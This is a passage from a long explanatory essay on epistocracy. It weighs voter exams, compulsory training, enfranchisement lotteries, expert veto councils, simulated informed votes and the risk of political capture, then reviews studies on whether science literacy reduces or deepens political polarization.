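smaller group's share of the electorate = 9 ÷ (42 + 9) ≈ 18%

Such a gap is likely. In US surveys, Black and Hispanic people score lower on political knowledge than non-Hispanic whites, and women score lower than men, according to *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*. Brennan himself expects that the people who passed an exam he designed would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed and male.

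Estlund objects that the people who pass the exam may share biases that outweigh the benefits of their knowledge, and that nobody can show this worry to be groundless. Neither Estlund nor Brennan thinks under-representation is necessarily wrong in itself.

The danger is clearest when a policy mainly burdens the smaller group. Suppose the reactor's waste would go near their homes, and 90% of them oppose the plan, compared with 35% of the larger group. If everyone votes, 51.5% are against the plan and it fails. If only those who pass the exam can vote, and they think like the rest of their group, 44.7% are against it and it goes ahead, even though no one has changed their mind. This is a worse decision if the reactor isn't worth the burden, but the larger group could be right that it is.

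Filtering voters by knowledge can also make the electorate less accurate, even if that knowledge is useful. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare this to statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because mostly people at high risk take them. Similarly, knowledge might improve everyone's judgement, but the people who have it might still be worse judges on average if whatever led them to acquire it also distorted their views. For example, a wealthy social circle may encourage its members to follow politics but also give them a narrow idea of what matters.

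Suppose the exam covers knowledge that makes anyone three percentage points more likely to be right about the reactor. The smaller group lives along the river that would cool the reactor, and knowing how low the water gets in summer makes its members 20 points more likely to be right.

| | Chance of being right if they pass | Chance of being right if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 46% (42 people) | 43% (28 people) |
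| Smaller group | 66% (9 people) | 63% (21 people) |
| Average | 49.5% | 51.6% |

The average for all 100 citizens is 50.5%. In a country of millions with independent votes, the full electorate would almost certainly choose correctly and the filtered one wrongly.

With these pass rates, the exam lowers average accuracy only if belonging to the smaller group helps about four times as much as having the knowledge that the exam tests. That is hard to believe for a question about reactor physics, but easier to believe for one that depends on local conditions or on how a policy affects poor households.

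Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect people who pass an exam to vote better than the public as a whole, because nobody can directly measure who votes correctly. Their conclusion seems too strong for technical questions. For example, researchers could ask voters to predict a reactor's cost or completion date, then check years later whether those who would have passed the exam predicted more accurately.

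Brennan defends an exam that some groups would pass less often than others by comparing it to the rule that surgeons need medical degrees. If past oppression keeps members of some groups out of medical school, he argues, the oppression is unjust but the rule is not. The comparison works for skill but not for conflicts of interest. A surgeon removing an appendix has the same aim for every patient, whereas voters may be deciding whose neighbourhood gets the waste. Brennan could answer that most people vote for what they think is good for the country, not for themselves. But Estlund argues that race, class and gender bias even people who mean well.

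The state could also correct the imbalance by counting each vote from the smaller group twice. In the river example, this would raise average accuracy to 52%, higher than if everyone voted. But the correction works only if the 9 members of the smaller group who passed are like the 21 who failed. Estlund doubts that they are, because whatever distorts educated people's judgement may come with the education. The state would also have to record every voter's race or class.

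Gibbons points out that an easier exam would exclude fewer people. If 95% of the larger group and 85% of the smaller group passed, the smaller group's share would fall only to about 28%. But such an exam would exclude just 8% of citizens, so it would be unlikely to improve many decisions.

### What an exam would miss

In *Against Democracy*, Brennan adds two more bad juries, one too confused to follow the trial and one that takes bribes. Kogelmann argues that an exam could keep out voters who are ignorant, irrational or confused, but not those who are prejudiced or corrupt. A voter who knows exactly where a reactor's waste will go may support the reactor for that reason. Examiners can test whether people reason well about ethics but not whether they will act on that reasoning, because anyone can tick a box that says they always try to do what is right.

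The state might look for outward signs of good character instead, such as volunteering. Kogelmann objects that once volunteering earns people a vote, those who only want the vote will volunteer too, and volunteering will no longer be much evidence of good character. Kogelmann thinks people would go to this trouble even for one vote in millions, and compares keen voters to sports fans, who spend a lot of money on a team although their cheering rarely affects the score. If this is right, a demanding exam would do little to deter the people who most enjoy taking sides.

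Brennan thinks motives are a smaller problem, because research shows that most people don't vote selfishly. Kogelmann examined the studies Brennan cites and found that unselfish votes are not always moral. In one study, self-interest did not explain why white Americans opposed busing, which transported children to other schools to end segregation. Racial intolerance and political conservatism explained their opposition better.

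Kogelmann shows that no exam can guarantee an electorate competent in Brennan's full sense. But universal suffrage doesn't screen for motives either, so an exam could still be an improvement. Kogelmann accepts this and says there isn't enough evidence to tell which system would cause more injustices. One reason to favour universal suffrage is that people who rarely vote can still turn out when a policy threatens them. In the 2020 US election, 70.9% of eligible white citizens voted, compared with 58.4% of other eligible citizens. Politicians who ignore the second group risk having more of its members vote next time, but people who had failed an exam would pose no such risk.

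Méndez (2021), in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy*, argues that a filtered electorate would also lack information. Supporters of epistocracy say voters usually want good results but choose the wrong means. Méndez accepts this but distinguishes between the content of a policy and the form it takes when a government carries it out. People learn from daily life which forms suit them. Voters who passed a climate exam might know that a carbon tax reduces emissions, but not that a yearly rebate comes too late for a family that struggles with every heating bill. Méndez thinks the people who passed would mostly belong to the same elite and so would know little about how others live. She prefers arrangements that help citizens and officials learn from each other, such as participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money.

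Gibbons doubts that this information is important enough to settle the matter. Making a policy work usually takes knowledge of politics and institutions, which uninformed voters lack. A filtered electorate might also gain more from its knowledge than it lost by being out of touch. Systems that give everyone at least one vote would still force politicians to pay some attention to what uninformed people want.

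Gibbons is right that Méndez hasn't shown that the losses would be greater than the gains. A yes-or-no ballot also reveals very little about how people want a policy carried out, and a good survey could reveal much more. But officials need a reason to act on the survey. In Brazil, health spending rose after more of poor people's votes were counted, though officials presumably already knew that poor mothers needed clinics.

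Gibbons thinks other problems with epistocracy are more serious, including the difficulty of testing motives and the risk that people in power will manipulate the exam.

### Training instead of a test

Michele Giavazzi, a political philosopher at the University of Munich, defends a requirement for voters without claiming that it would improve decisions. *Political Equality and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (Giavazzi 2024) begins with housemates who clean their house together. Each owes the others a reasonable effort, and they can fairly complain if someone is careless. Giavazzi argues that voting is also a shared task, so voters owe one another some care in deciding how to vote, even though a single careless vote changes nothing. Giavazzi adds that people may take some steps to enforce the duties they owe each other.

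Giavazzi proposes compulsory training as part of voter registration. Anyone who attended could vote, without taking a test. The sessions might include debates, simulated votes, and panels of experts and politicians from across the political spectrum. The factual teaching could cover only uncontroversial points about how government works, to keep it neutral. Giavazzi opposes a test because it would make voters answer to examiners instead of to each other, and because people might do only what they needed to pass.

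The training is meant to avoid two common complaints about knowledge requirements, that they insult some citizens and rank others above them. Professors would have to attend along with everyone else, and nobody would receive a score. Giavazzi imagines housemates who meet to choose an energy supplier and tell one who refuses to come that the rest will decide anyway. The absent housemate isn't subordinate to the others, because the meetings are still open. The analogy is weaker for a country, because a few housemates can more easily move a meeting to suit someone who works nights, and anyone who dislikes the arrangement can more easily move out.

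In *Citizens' Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Giavazzi restates the proposal as periodic training and admits that politicians might try to design it to exclude their opponents.

*Second-Order Political Equality and the Limits of Civic Accountability* replied to Giavazzi in the same journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, in spring 2026. It objects that Giavazzi's requirement would favour one idea of voting over other reasonable ones. Giavazzi sees a vote as a considered answer to the question of what the country should do, but some citizens may see it as a way to protect their interests or support their community. The reply also argues that a duty strong enough to justify restricting the vote has to depend on whether fulfilling it does any good, in which case Giavazzi needs claims about results after all.

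The objection about results is more damaging. If researchers found that people voted just as carelessly after the training as before, it would be hard to justify telling a nurse who had missed it because of a night shift that she had let her fellow citizens down and could not vote. Giavazzi comes close to conceding this in a footnote, writing that whether compulsory training for university teachers is permissible may depend on whether it works.

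The objection about the purpose of voting matters less in a technical referendum, because people who vote to protect their own interests also need to know what a measure would do. An evening with engineers from both sides of a reactor campaign would help almost any voter and bring the referendum a little closer to a jury trial. But this is a better argument for offering the session than for requiring it, because attendance can differ between groups just as pass rates do. If 70% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group came, the smaller group's share of the electorate would fall from 30% to about 23%. Giavazzi suggests paying people to attend, as ancient Athens paid citizens to attend its assembly. Payment would probably narrow the gap, and enough people might then come without the threat of losing their vote.

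## Lotteries, vetoes and simulated informed votes: giving knowledge more weight without an exam

Training every voter before every referendum would be expensive. Claudio López-Guerra, a political scientist at the University of Richmond, would train only a small random sample of citizens and let nobody else vote. Other writers would keep universal suffrage but let a council of experts veto laws, put specialists in charge of a single field, or use statistics to estimate how a better-informed public would have voted. None of these proposals would require ordinary citizens to pass a test before voting.

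### Picking voters at random and then informing them

*Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (López-Guerra, 2021) describes a lottery that selects a sample of citizens before each election. Everyone else loses the vote for that election. Those selected can vote only after studying the options, perhaps by questioning experts and discussing the answers. They resemble a citizens' panel, except that they make up the whole electorate.

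The lottery largely avoids the demographic objection. A group that makes up 30% of citizens will make up about 30% of a random sample of 1,000, usually within three percentage points. But, as with Condorcet's voters, luck matters more when fewer people vote. If the country splits 51 to 49, a sample of 1,000 will favour the less popular side about a quarter of the time.

Lottery voters would also have more reason to study the issue. In the earlier example of a reactor referendum with 10 million voters, each had about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. With 1,000 voters and equally uncertain polls, the chance is about one in a hundred. A purely selfish voter would still gain less than $6 from 20 hours of reading, but anyone who cared even slightly about the rest of the country would have a strong reason to read.

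Jason Brennan doubts that a few days of discussion can teach people enough, since many undergraduates don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester. López-Guerra replies that voters need to know what a policy is likely to do, but not why, just as parents can decide on brain surgery for a child after consulting several neurologists. He suggests that fifty randomly chosen economics professors could rate the candidates' claims, and voters would see the ratings. He models this on a panel of economists who assessed the 2017 Republican tax bill. Only 2% agreed that it would promote growth.

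This is a good reply to Brennan, but it makes the lottery look less necessary. If voters can absorb the experts' verdict in a few seconds, the government could print it on every ballot paper and let everyone vote. López-Guerra needs evidence that people who would ignore the verdict on a ballot paper would take it seriously in a training session.

López-Guerra argues that the lottery treats citizens as equals, because everyone has the same chance of selection and nobody ranks them. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* objects that the lottery conflicts with rule by the people. In *The enfranchisement lottery* (2011), López-Guerra had concluded that universal suffrage was better on balance, because people are more likely to think it fair, which helps keep a country stable. The 2021 article claims only that no other way of allocating votes clearly beats the lottery in the places that suit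 it best.

### A council that can veto laws

Brennan outlines an "epistocratic veto" in *Against Democracy*, a National Interest essay with the same title as his book. Everyone votes for a legislature, which passes laws as usual. A council of highly knowledgeable people can strike down laws but can't write them. Brennan compares this to judges striking down unconstitutional laws, and suggests that a board of economists might veto trade barriers.

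Because the council is small, its entry requirements can be much tougher than any exam for voters. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, points out that examiners could also test how well candidates reason, for example by asking them to state the best case for a view they oppose. Testing millions of voters this way would cost too much.

A council like this could stop a legislature from banning a vaccine over a false claim about its ingredients, but it could not make the legislature pay for vaccinations, so it would be useful only when doing nothing was better than passing the law. Its members would also have less to guide them than judges, who have the text of a constitution. A law that closes every reactor might come from a mistaken fear of radiation, or from a considered refusal to leave waste for later generations. Only the mistaken fear would justify a veto, and the council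 would have to guess which motive was behind the law.

### Specialists in charge of one field

In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, the philosopher Anne Jeffrey would give an expert body full control of a narrower area, such as public health or disaster relief. She sets three conditions for such a body. First, it must have the best available knowledge of a subject that isn't mainly political, and outsiders must be unable to work that knowledge out. Second, people must have good reason to believe what the body tells them. Third, it must be able to issue orders that the state enforces. Ordinary regulatory agencies usually don't qualify, because their authority comes from elected officials. In one of Jeffrey's examples, the US weather service merges with the federal emergency agency, and a forecast of disaster triggers the agency's powers without a decision by a president or governor.

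The main attraction is that nobody has to define political competence, because meteorologists, for example, already have standards for judging who is good at meteorology. Jeffrey's real-world example, the World Trade Organization's ruling on a European ban on seal products, is less convincing. The organisation's authority comes from a treaty that governments signed, and it accepted the ban's aim because many Europeans had moral objections to seal hunting, which are not a matter for experts.

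Jeffrey worries most that citizens who have to both believe and obey the experts would have no say. Jeffrey proposes that experts offer several acceptable options, so that people can choose according to their values. For example, a health agency could require a town with lead in its water to choose between replacing the pipes, treating the water and giving every home a filter. Jeffrey admits that such choices can be unfair. If people who refuse to evacuate during an epidemic for religious reasons have to pay a fine, the poorest of them have no real choice. Citizens also can't each choose their own option on some questions, such as whether their region has a reactor.

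Gibbons recommends specialist bodies that already have a good record, and cites the economist Garett Jones on central banks. Jones argues that countries whose central banks are independent of politicians have lower inflation and fewer financial crises. This may be partly because countries that particularly dislike inflation are more likely to make their central banks independent. Central banking also suits delegation unusually well, because anyone can check the inflation figures every month, which isn't possible with forecasts about buried waste.

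### How to simulate an informed vote

A simulated informed vote can be held without excluding anyone or appointing a council. Scott Althaus, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the method to study opinion surveys. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) proposes using it to decide elections, and Brennan favours a similar system.

Voters state their choice, give details such as their age, income and education, and take a short quiz. Analysts then use regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to estimate how choices vary with quiz scores among people with the same background. From this they estimate how each voter would have chosen with a perfect score and the same background, and add up those votes.

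Suppose 1,000 people vote on building a reactor and take a quiz with four questions. Half of them have degrees. The regression produces this formula:

log(odds of voting yes) = −1.05 + 0.18 × correct answers + 0.81 if the voter has no degree

People without degrees are more favourable than people with degrees at every score, perhaps because they want the construction jobs. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of a yes vote by about 1.2. Someone without a degree who got one answer right has odds of 0.94 to 1, a 49% chance of voting yes. Three more correct answers would raise the odds to 1.63 to 1, a 62% chance.

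| Voters | Correct answers | Number | Actual yes votes | Estimated yes votes at full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With degrees | 2 | 200 | 67 | 84 |
| With degrees | 4 | 300 | 126 | 126 |
| Without degrees | 1 | 400 | 194 | 248 |
| Without degrees | 4 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 449 (45%) | 520 (52%) |

The reactor loses the real vote but wins the simulated one. It would also have lost if an exam had admitted only the 400 people with full marks, because 188 of them (47%) voted yes. Three-quarters of those 400 have degrees, and graduates like the reactor less than non-graduates do, so the exam gives graduates too much weight, while the simulation keeps both groups at their true size.

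The example assumes that knowledge affects both groups in the same way. If it made graduates less favourable and other people more favourable, the analysts would need a separate multiplier for each group.

### What published simulations found

Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus found full knowledge would change a person's estimated chance of supporting a policy by 12.8 percentage points on average. It would change the public's overall support by only 6.5 points, because individual changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The simulated informed public was less conservative than the actual public on environmental issues and more conservative about the limits of government.

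Elections usually come out the same way when researchers simulate fully informed voters. The political scientist Larry Bartels simulated six US presidential elections and found that incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, but no result changed. Similar studies found a likely change in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. Those countries have more parties, so small shifts can matter more.

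Ahlstrom-Vij also simulated Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that included six questions about politics. The result depended on what the model held constant:

| Estimate | Support for Remain |
|---|---|
| Votes people reported in the survey | 49.4% |
| Full knowledge, holding constant background, party and union membership | 54.5% |
| Full knowledge, holding constant background only | 55.7% |
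| Full knowledge, holding constant all of these and authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% |

Remain actually got 48.1%. It wins a majority in all three models, but their estimates differ by 3.8 points, which was also Leave's winning margin. In a closer contest, the choice of model could determine which side wins.

That choice is partly a matter of judgement. Holding too little constant might assign a miner the opinions of a well-informed banker, while holding too much constant can hide the real effects of knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij would normally not hold authoritarian attitudes constant, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether people develop them, but suggests averaging several reasonable models.

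### Is it really the knowledge?

The simulation assumes that people who score well differ from others of the same background only in what they know. But people who enjoy technology may learn more about reactors and also like them more. The regression would then attribute to knowledge some of the support that comes from enjoying technology. If knowledge explains only half of the link between scores and support in the example, informed support is 48.5% instead of 52%, and the reactor loses. The votes and quiz scores would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show how much of the link is due to knowledge.

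There is some reason to think this happens. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that people who did well on a 17-question political quiz put more effort into attacking arguments they disliked. Gibbons suggests that political commitment may lead people both to learn more and to reason this way. If so, giving a lukewarm voter a perfect score in the simulation would also add some of an enthusiast's opinions. Controlling for party membership would help only a little, because members of the same party differ in commitment.

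Ahlstrom-Vij answers that well-informed partisans are better at finding policies that fit their values. That may be true of taxes, where values matter a lot, but it is less reassuring when the question is whether a waste site will leak. Ahlstrom-Vij also notes that the estimated changes are largest among groups that usually know less about politics, such as people who left high school early. This is weak evidence that the quiz measures knowledge. People with low scores are further from full marks, so a quiz that measured enthusiasm instead would produce much the same pattern.

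Ahlstrom-Vij grants that David Estlund's worry about hidden biases applies to any measure of knowledge. An experiment could do more to settle the issue than another regression. Researchers could choose people at random, teach them about reactors for several months and compare their new opinions with what the model had predicted. A weekend course would probably be too short, because Ahlstrom-Vij thinks being well informed includes habits of thought that take longer to develop.

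### Who would write the quiz?

In the interview *Epistocracy* (Illing, 2018), Brennan proposes paying 500 randomly chosen citizens to discuss what voters should know and write the questions. He thinks people are good at this even when they don't know the answers, much as a ten-year-old can say what makes a good spouse without being ready to choose one.

The 500 citizens could plausibly write a good quiz for a general election, where most people would agree that voters should know what the candidates propose. For a referendum on a reactor, they would need specialists to explain which facts matter. By the time they had learned enough to write a good quiz, they could probably give a useful opinion on the reactor itself, which a citizens' panel could do without any statistical regression.

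Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the exact questions matter little, because people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. That link is harder to rely on for technical questions, since someone who can name several foreign leaders may not know where a reactor's spent fuel goes.

A quiz could also be biased by its choice of topics, as an exam could, even if every question was fair and accurate. If most of the questions were about how few deaths nuclear power causes compared with coal, its supporters would probably get the best scores, and the regression would treat other people's opposition as a result of ignorance. Campaigns could also skew the results by teaching their supporters the answers.

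### Would the losing side accept the result?

In the example, 551 of the 1,000 voters opposed the reactor and would get it anyway. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this would not override their wishes, because people's real preferences are the ones they would have if they were informed. Someone who votes to cut immigration to help the economy, and then learns that the cut did harm, may well say "that isn't what I wanted". This is convincing for someone who learns something and changes their mind, but the reactor's opponents haven't changed theirs. The model estimates that full knowledge would add 54 yes votes among the 400 people with the lowest score, but it can't identify which of them would switch.

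Ahlstrom-Vij also cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept decisions when they feel listened to. Under the proposal, interviewers would talk to voters at length about their views. But about 33.6 million people voted in the 2016 referendum, and half an hour with each would take almost 17 million hours. Interviewing only a sample would take much less time, but most people would miss the conversation that is supposed to win them over.

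Losers also need a way to check the result. Party observers can watch officials count ballots, and Brennan's essay proposes publishing the data so that any statistician can repeat the calculation. In a small town, though, a record of someone's age, job and religion could reveal how that person voted. Statisticians might also disagree about the model, as the referendum example shows. Fixing the model by law before the vote would stop officials from choosing one to suit the result, but the losers could still object to the model. A safer first step would be to publish the simulated result next to the real one, which would still decide the vote.

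### The problem of political capture

All these designs create new opportunities for cheating. A government could choose the experts who brief the voters selected by lottery, write the entry test for the council or pick the quiz questions. In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons considers a bad case in which one party controls a political exam and wants to use it to stay in power.

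Gibbons thinks the party would face two obstacles. Its opponents could go to court, as Americans have sometimes done successfully against gerrymandering (drawing electoral boundaries to favour one group), or they could teach their supporters the answers. But Gibbons admits that neither is very strong. In 2019 the US Supreme Court decided that federal courts can't rule on gerrymandering for party advantage. And it is easier for a government to pick questions its supporters can already answer than for its opponents to teach millions of people.

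Gibbons's main reply is that democratic governments already have other powers they could abuse in the same way. They can suppress their opponents' claims as misinformation, admit immigrants likely to support them, or tax hostile groups until they move away. If the risk of capture rules out epistocracy, it may rule out some of these powers too.

This shows that a risk of abuse isn't a decisive objection by itself. But voters can usually remove a government that abuses its power to tax, and they may not be able to remove one that controls whose votes count. Gibbons's examples partly answer this, since immigration and taxes can also change the electorate, though usually more slowly. The literacy tests in the American South helped the people who ran them stay in power for about 75 years. Capture is less dangerous in a body like Jeffrey's weather service, which has no control over elections.

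### The bargain behind universal suffrage

Simon Goldstein's objection to the veto council would apply even if nobody rigged the council. *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* (Goldstein 2026) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why elites gave poor people the vote. When elites feared a revolution, they could promise to share their wealth, but the poor had reason to expect them to break the promise once the danger had passed. Universal suffrage made the promise believable because it gave the majority power over taxes and spending, and elites could not easily take the vote back.

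Suppose a revolution would be worth 5 units a year to the poor. Elites offer them 6, but the poor can threaten a revolt only one year in four and expect payment only in those years. The offer is worth 1.5 a year on average, so they revolt. If they have the vote, they can tax the rich every year and get the full 6, so they have no reason to revolt. But if a council strikes down a quarter of what they vote for, they get 4.5, and revolution is again the better choice.

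Goldstein proves a more general version of this: democratic institutions prevent a revolution under fewer conditions when there is a veto council. Goldstein assumes that the council's preferences differ systematically from those of the median voter, the person in the middle of the political range. That is likely if council members are richer and better educated than most people.

The proof doesn't show how large the effect would be. Goldstein gives reasons to think it could be significant but leaves its size as an empirical question. Democracies also have trouble keeping their promises to the majority, and Goldstein doesn't settle how the two problems compare.

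In 1909 the British House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. After two general elections, the Parliament Act of 1911 ended its veto over money bills and let it only delay most others. The unelected chamber blocked redistribution, which is consistent with Goldstein's argument, but this led to reform rather than revolution. A council of scientists, chosen for knowledge rather than birth, might behave differently. If it could veto only laws on matters such as radiation limits, it would rarely affect how a country shares its wealth. A council that could veto a rebate on a carbon tax would be much closer to the case that worries Goldstein.

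## Does scientific literacy bring agreement? The climate-risk study and the work that followed

In the simulated reactor vote, each correct answer made people more likely to vote yes, whether or not they had a degree. But knowledge doesn't always move everyone in the same direction. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, found that Americans who knew more science disagreed with one another about climate change more than those who knew less did. This casts doubt on the hope that a literacy requirement would bring voters closer to the scientific evidence, and so to one another.

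### The survey of 1,540 Americans

Kahan and his co-authors compared two hypotheses about why many Americans worried less about climate change than scientists did. The "science comprehension thesis" is that people know too little science to follow the evidence, so they rely on gut feelings, which make a slow, distant danger seem small. If so, people who know more science and are better with numbers should worry more, and cultural groups should disagree less as their members' knowledge increases. The "cultural cognition thesis" is that people see risks in whatever way fits the values of their groups. In that case, the groups should disagree however much their members know.

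In January 2010 the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 US adults online. Respondents rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10 and answered eight of the nine standard science questions (all except the one about moving continents). They also answered 14 problems testing numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one of the harder problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Only 12% of respondents worked out that the ball costs five cents.

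The study measured cultural outlook with twelve statements. Six were about hierarchy, including "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country", and six were about how far government should interfere in people's lives. The researchers called people in the top half of both scales hierarchical individualists, and people in the bottom half of both egalitarian communitarians. Most were not extreme in their politics. The average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican.

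Across the whole sample, people who knew more science worried very slightly less about climate change. The correlation was −0.05 for the science questions and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. In a post on Cultural Cognition, the research group's website, Kahan reports that the less worried respondents got 12.6 of the 22 questions right on average, and the more worried got 12.3.

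Culture mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. Higher scores went with slightly more worry among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The table shows the ratings that the researchers' regressions imply for people with fairly strong values of each kind. Low and high scorers are one standard deviation below and above the average on the combined test.

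| Perceived risk, 0 to 10 | Climate: low scorers | Climate: high scorers | Nuclear power: low scorers | Nuclear power: high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 8.2 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gap | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The gap on climate change was about a point wider among high scorers, but most of it was already there among low scorers. When the model allowed for this widening, it explained 31% of the variation in climate ratings, up from 30%. On nuclear power the gap also widened by about a point, but high scorers in both groups were less worried than low scorers.

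Kahan and colleagues think it makes sense for individuals to side with their group. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but a worker at an Oklahoma City oil refinery who worries about warming may lose friends, and so may a Boston English professor who calls it a hoax. This is close to Caplan's rational irrationality, except that the reward for a false belief is acceptance by other people. The researchers suggest that people who know more science are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it.

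A one-time survey can't confirm that explanation. The researchers didn't teach anyone science, so they couldn't see whether learning it drives people apart. People who do well on science quizzes may also follow the news more closely and know better what their own side thinks, which could widen the gap without any clever reasoning. Kahan writes in his post that scientific literacy does not itself cause the conflict. He blames the fact that people's views on climate change have become a sign of which side they are on.

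The risk rating is also an imperfect measure of whether people accept the science. There is no scientifically correct choice between a 6 and an 8, because the rating depends partly on how much someone minds the harm. The researchers reply that such ratings correlate highly with more specific beliefs about the facts.

### A vote limited to the better-informed half

Suppose 4,000 people vote on a carbon tax. Half are egalitarians and half are individualists, and half of each group scores above the middle on a science test:

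| | Egalitarians in favour | Individualists in favour | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring half | 650 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| Higher-scoring half | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 |

Support is 50% whether everyone votes or only the higher-scoring half does, but the gap between the two groups grows from 45 percentage points to 60 when the vote is restricted. The exam takes the vote from 2,000 people and leaves an electorate that will find it harder to compromise.

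The result could change if one group passed more often, as the demographic objection holds. In the 2010 survey, hierarchical individualists scored slightly higher than egalitarian communitarians on both tests, which suggests that this could happen to a small degree. Greater agreement within each group also makes its members' mistakes more alike, which weakens the protection the jury theorem offers.

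In a vote on a reactor, by contrast, a science exam would probably make the electorate more favourable to nuclear power, because high scorers in both groups worried less about it. Supporters of an exam could call this an improvement, since specialists tend to rate the risks of nuclear power lower than the public does. But men score higher than women on science quizzes and tend to worry less about nuclear power, and these estimates do not adjust for sex. Part of the shift may therefore come from the larger share of men among those who pass, rather than from their knowledge of science.

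### Which issues divide people who know more

Findings about climate change may not hold for other scientific subjects. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 subjects that a separate group had rated as politically divisive. Participants also took a 12-question science quiz and three tests of reasoning. The first test used puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, the second measured willingness to change one's mind when the evidence changes, and the third measured how easily people find depth in random nonsense such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

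Across all 17 subjects, agreement with the scientific position had a correlation of about 0.36 with science quiz scores and only about −0.15 with political ideology, with conservatives agreeing slightly less. Ideology was the better predictor on global warming, evolution, the big bang and ambiguity in biological sex, where liberals were closer to the scientific position. Knowledge was the better predictor on the other 13 subjects taken together. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of what people believed.

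They also checked whether good reasoners in each party moved towards the scientific position or away from it. These are some of the correlations in the larger sample, where a positive number means that better reasoners were closer to the science:

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| The big bang | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Safety of vaccines | 0.46 | 0.48 |
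| Safety of genetically modified food | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Rejecting "detox" treatments | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Safety of nuclear power | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Better reasoning went with opposite views in the two parties on only three subjects, and on none in the smaller sample. In that sample, Republicans who reasoned well were about as likely to accept global warming as those who did not. Across both samples and both parties, 40 of the 68 correlations were clearly positive and six were clearly negative.

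These totals depend on which subjects are included, and some of the "scientific" answers are debatable, such as those on the causes of the gender pay gap. But the answers on vaccines and genetically modified food aren't debatable in this way. Many people object strongly to both, yet better reasoners in both parties were more likely to accept that they are safe.

The science of global warming is not obviously harder than the science of vaccines, so difficulty can't explain the difference. Pennycook and colleagues point to earlier research on how conservative think tanks and politicians turned global warming into a partisan issue. Evolution and the big bang conflict with some religious teachings, and in the smaller sample, religious belief predicted people's answers on both topics better than ideology did.

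A new subject can quickly become divisive. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus related polarization* describes a survey that followed 1,267 US residents from February to July 2020. Political differences over COVID-19 were greater among people who scored higher on tests of numerical ability and vocabulary, only months after most of them first heard of the virus. A government that designs an exam before a referendum campaign can't be sure that the subject will still be neutral by polling day.

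### Do numerate people twist the numbers?

High scorers could be more divided because they are better at defending their own side, as Kahan believes. When people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, psychologists call it motivated reasoning. In 2017 Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues published an experiment in which numerate people seemed to do this more than others.

Participants had to interpret the results of an invented study. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so these figures support gun control.

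Numerate people were more likely to get the right answer when the numbers were about a skin cream, or when they were about gun control and the right answer suited their politics. When the right answer about gun control went against their politics, they did no better than anyone else.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as the original. They used the same numbers but added four subjects, including immigration and taxes. Kahan and Peters had argued that earlier replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative, so Stagnaro and his colleagues first checked with one of the original authors that their own sample would be good enough.

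People were 9 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, so they did engage in motivated reasoning. But being good with numbers helped just as much when the answer went against their politics. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, only the less numerate half showed a clear bias, although the difference between the halves could have been due to chance. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, one other independent team, in Australia, had reproduced the original result, while six had failed to and three had mixed results.

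Studies of other subjects also give little reason to think that numerate people are more biased. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate participants were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies. The evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured results they agreed with. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports that among 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at reading tables on masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Americans disagreed bitterly about these measures at the time, so people can evidently read a table correctly and still disagree about policy.

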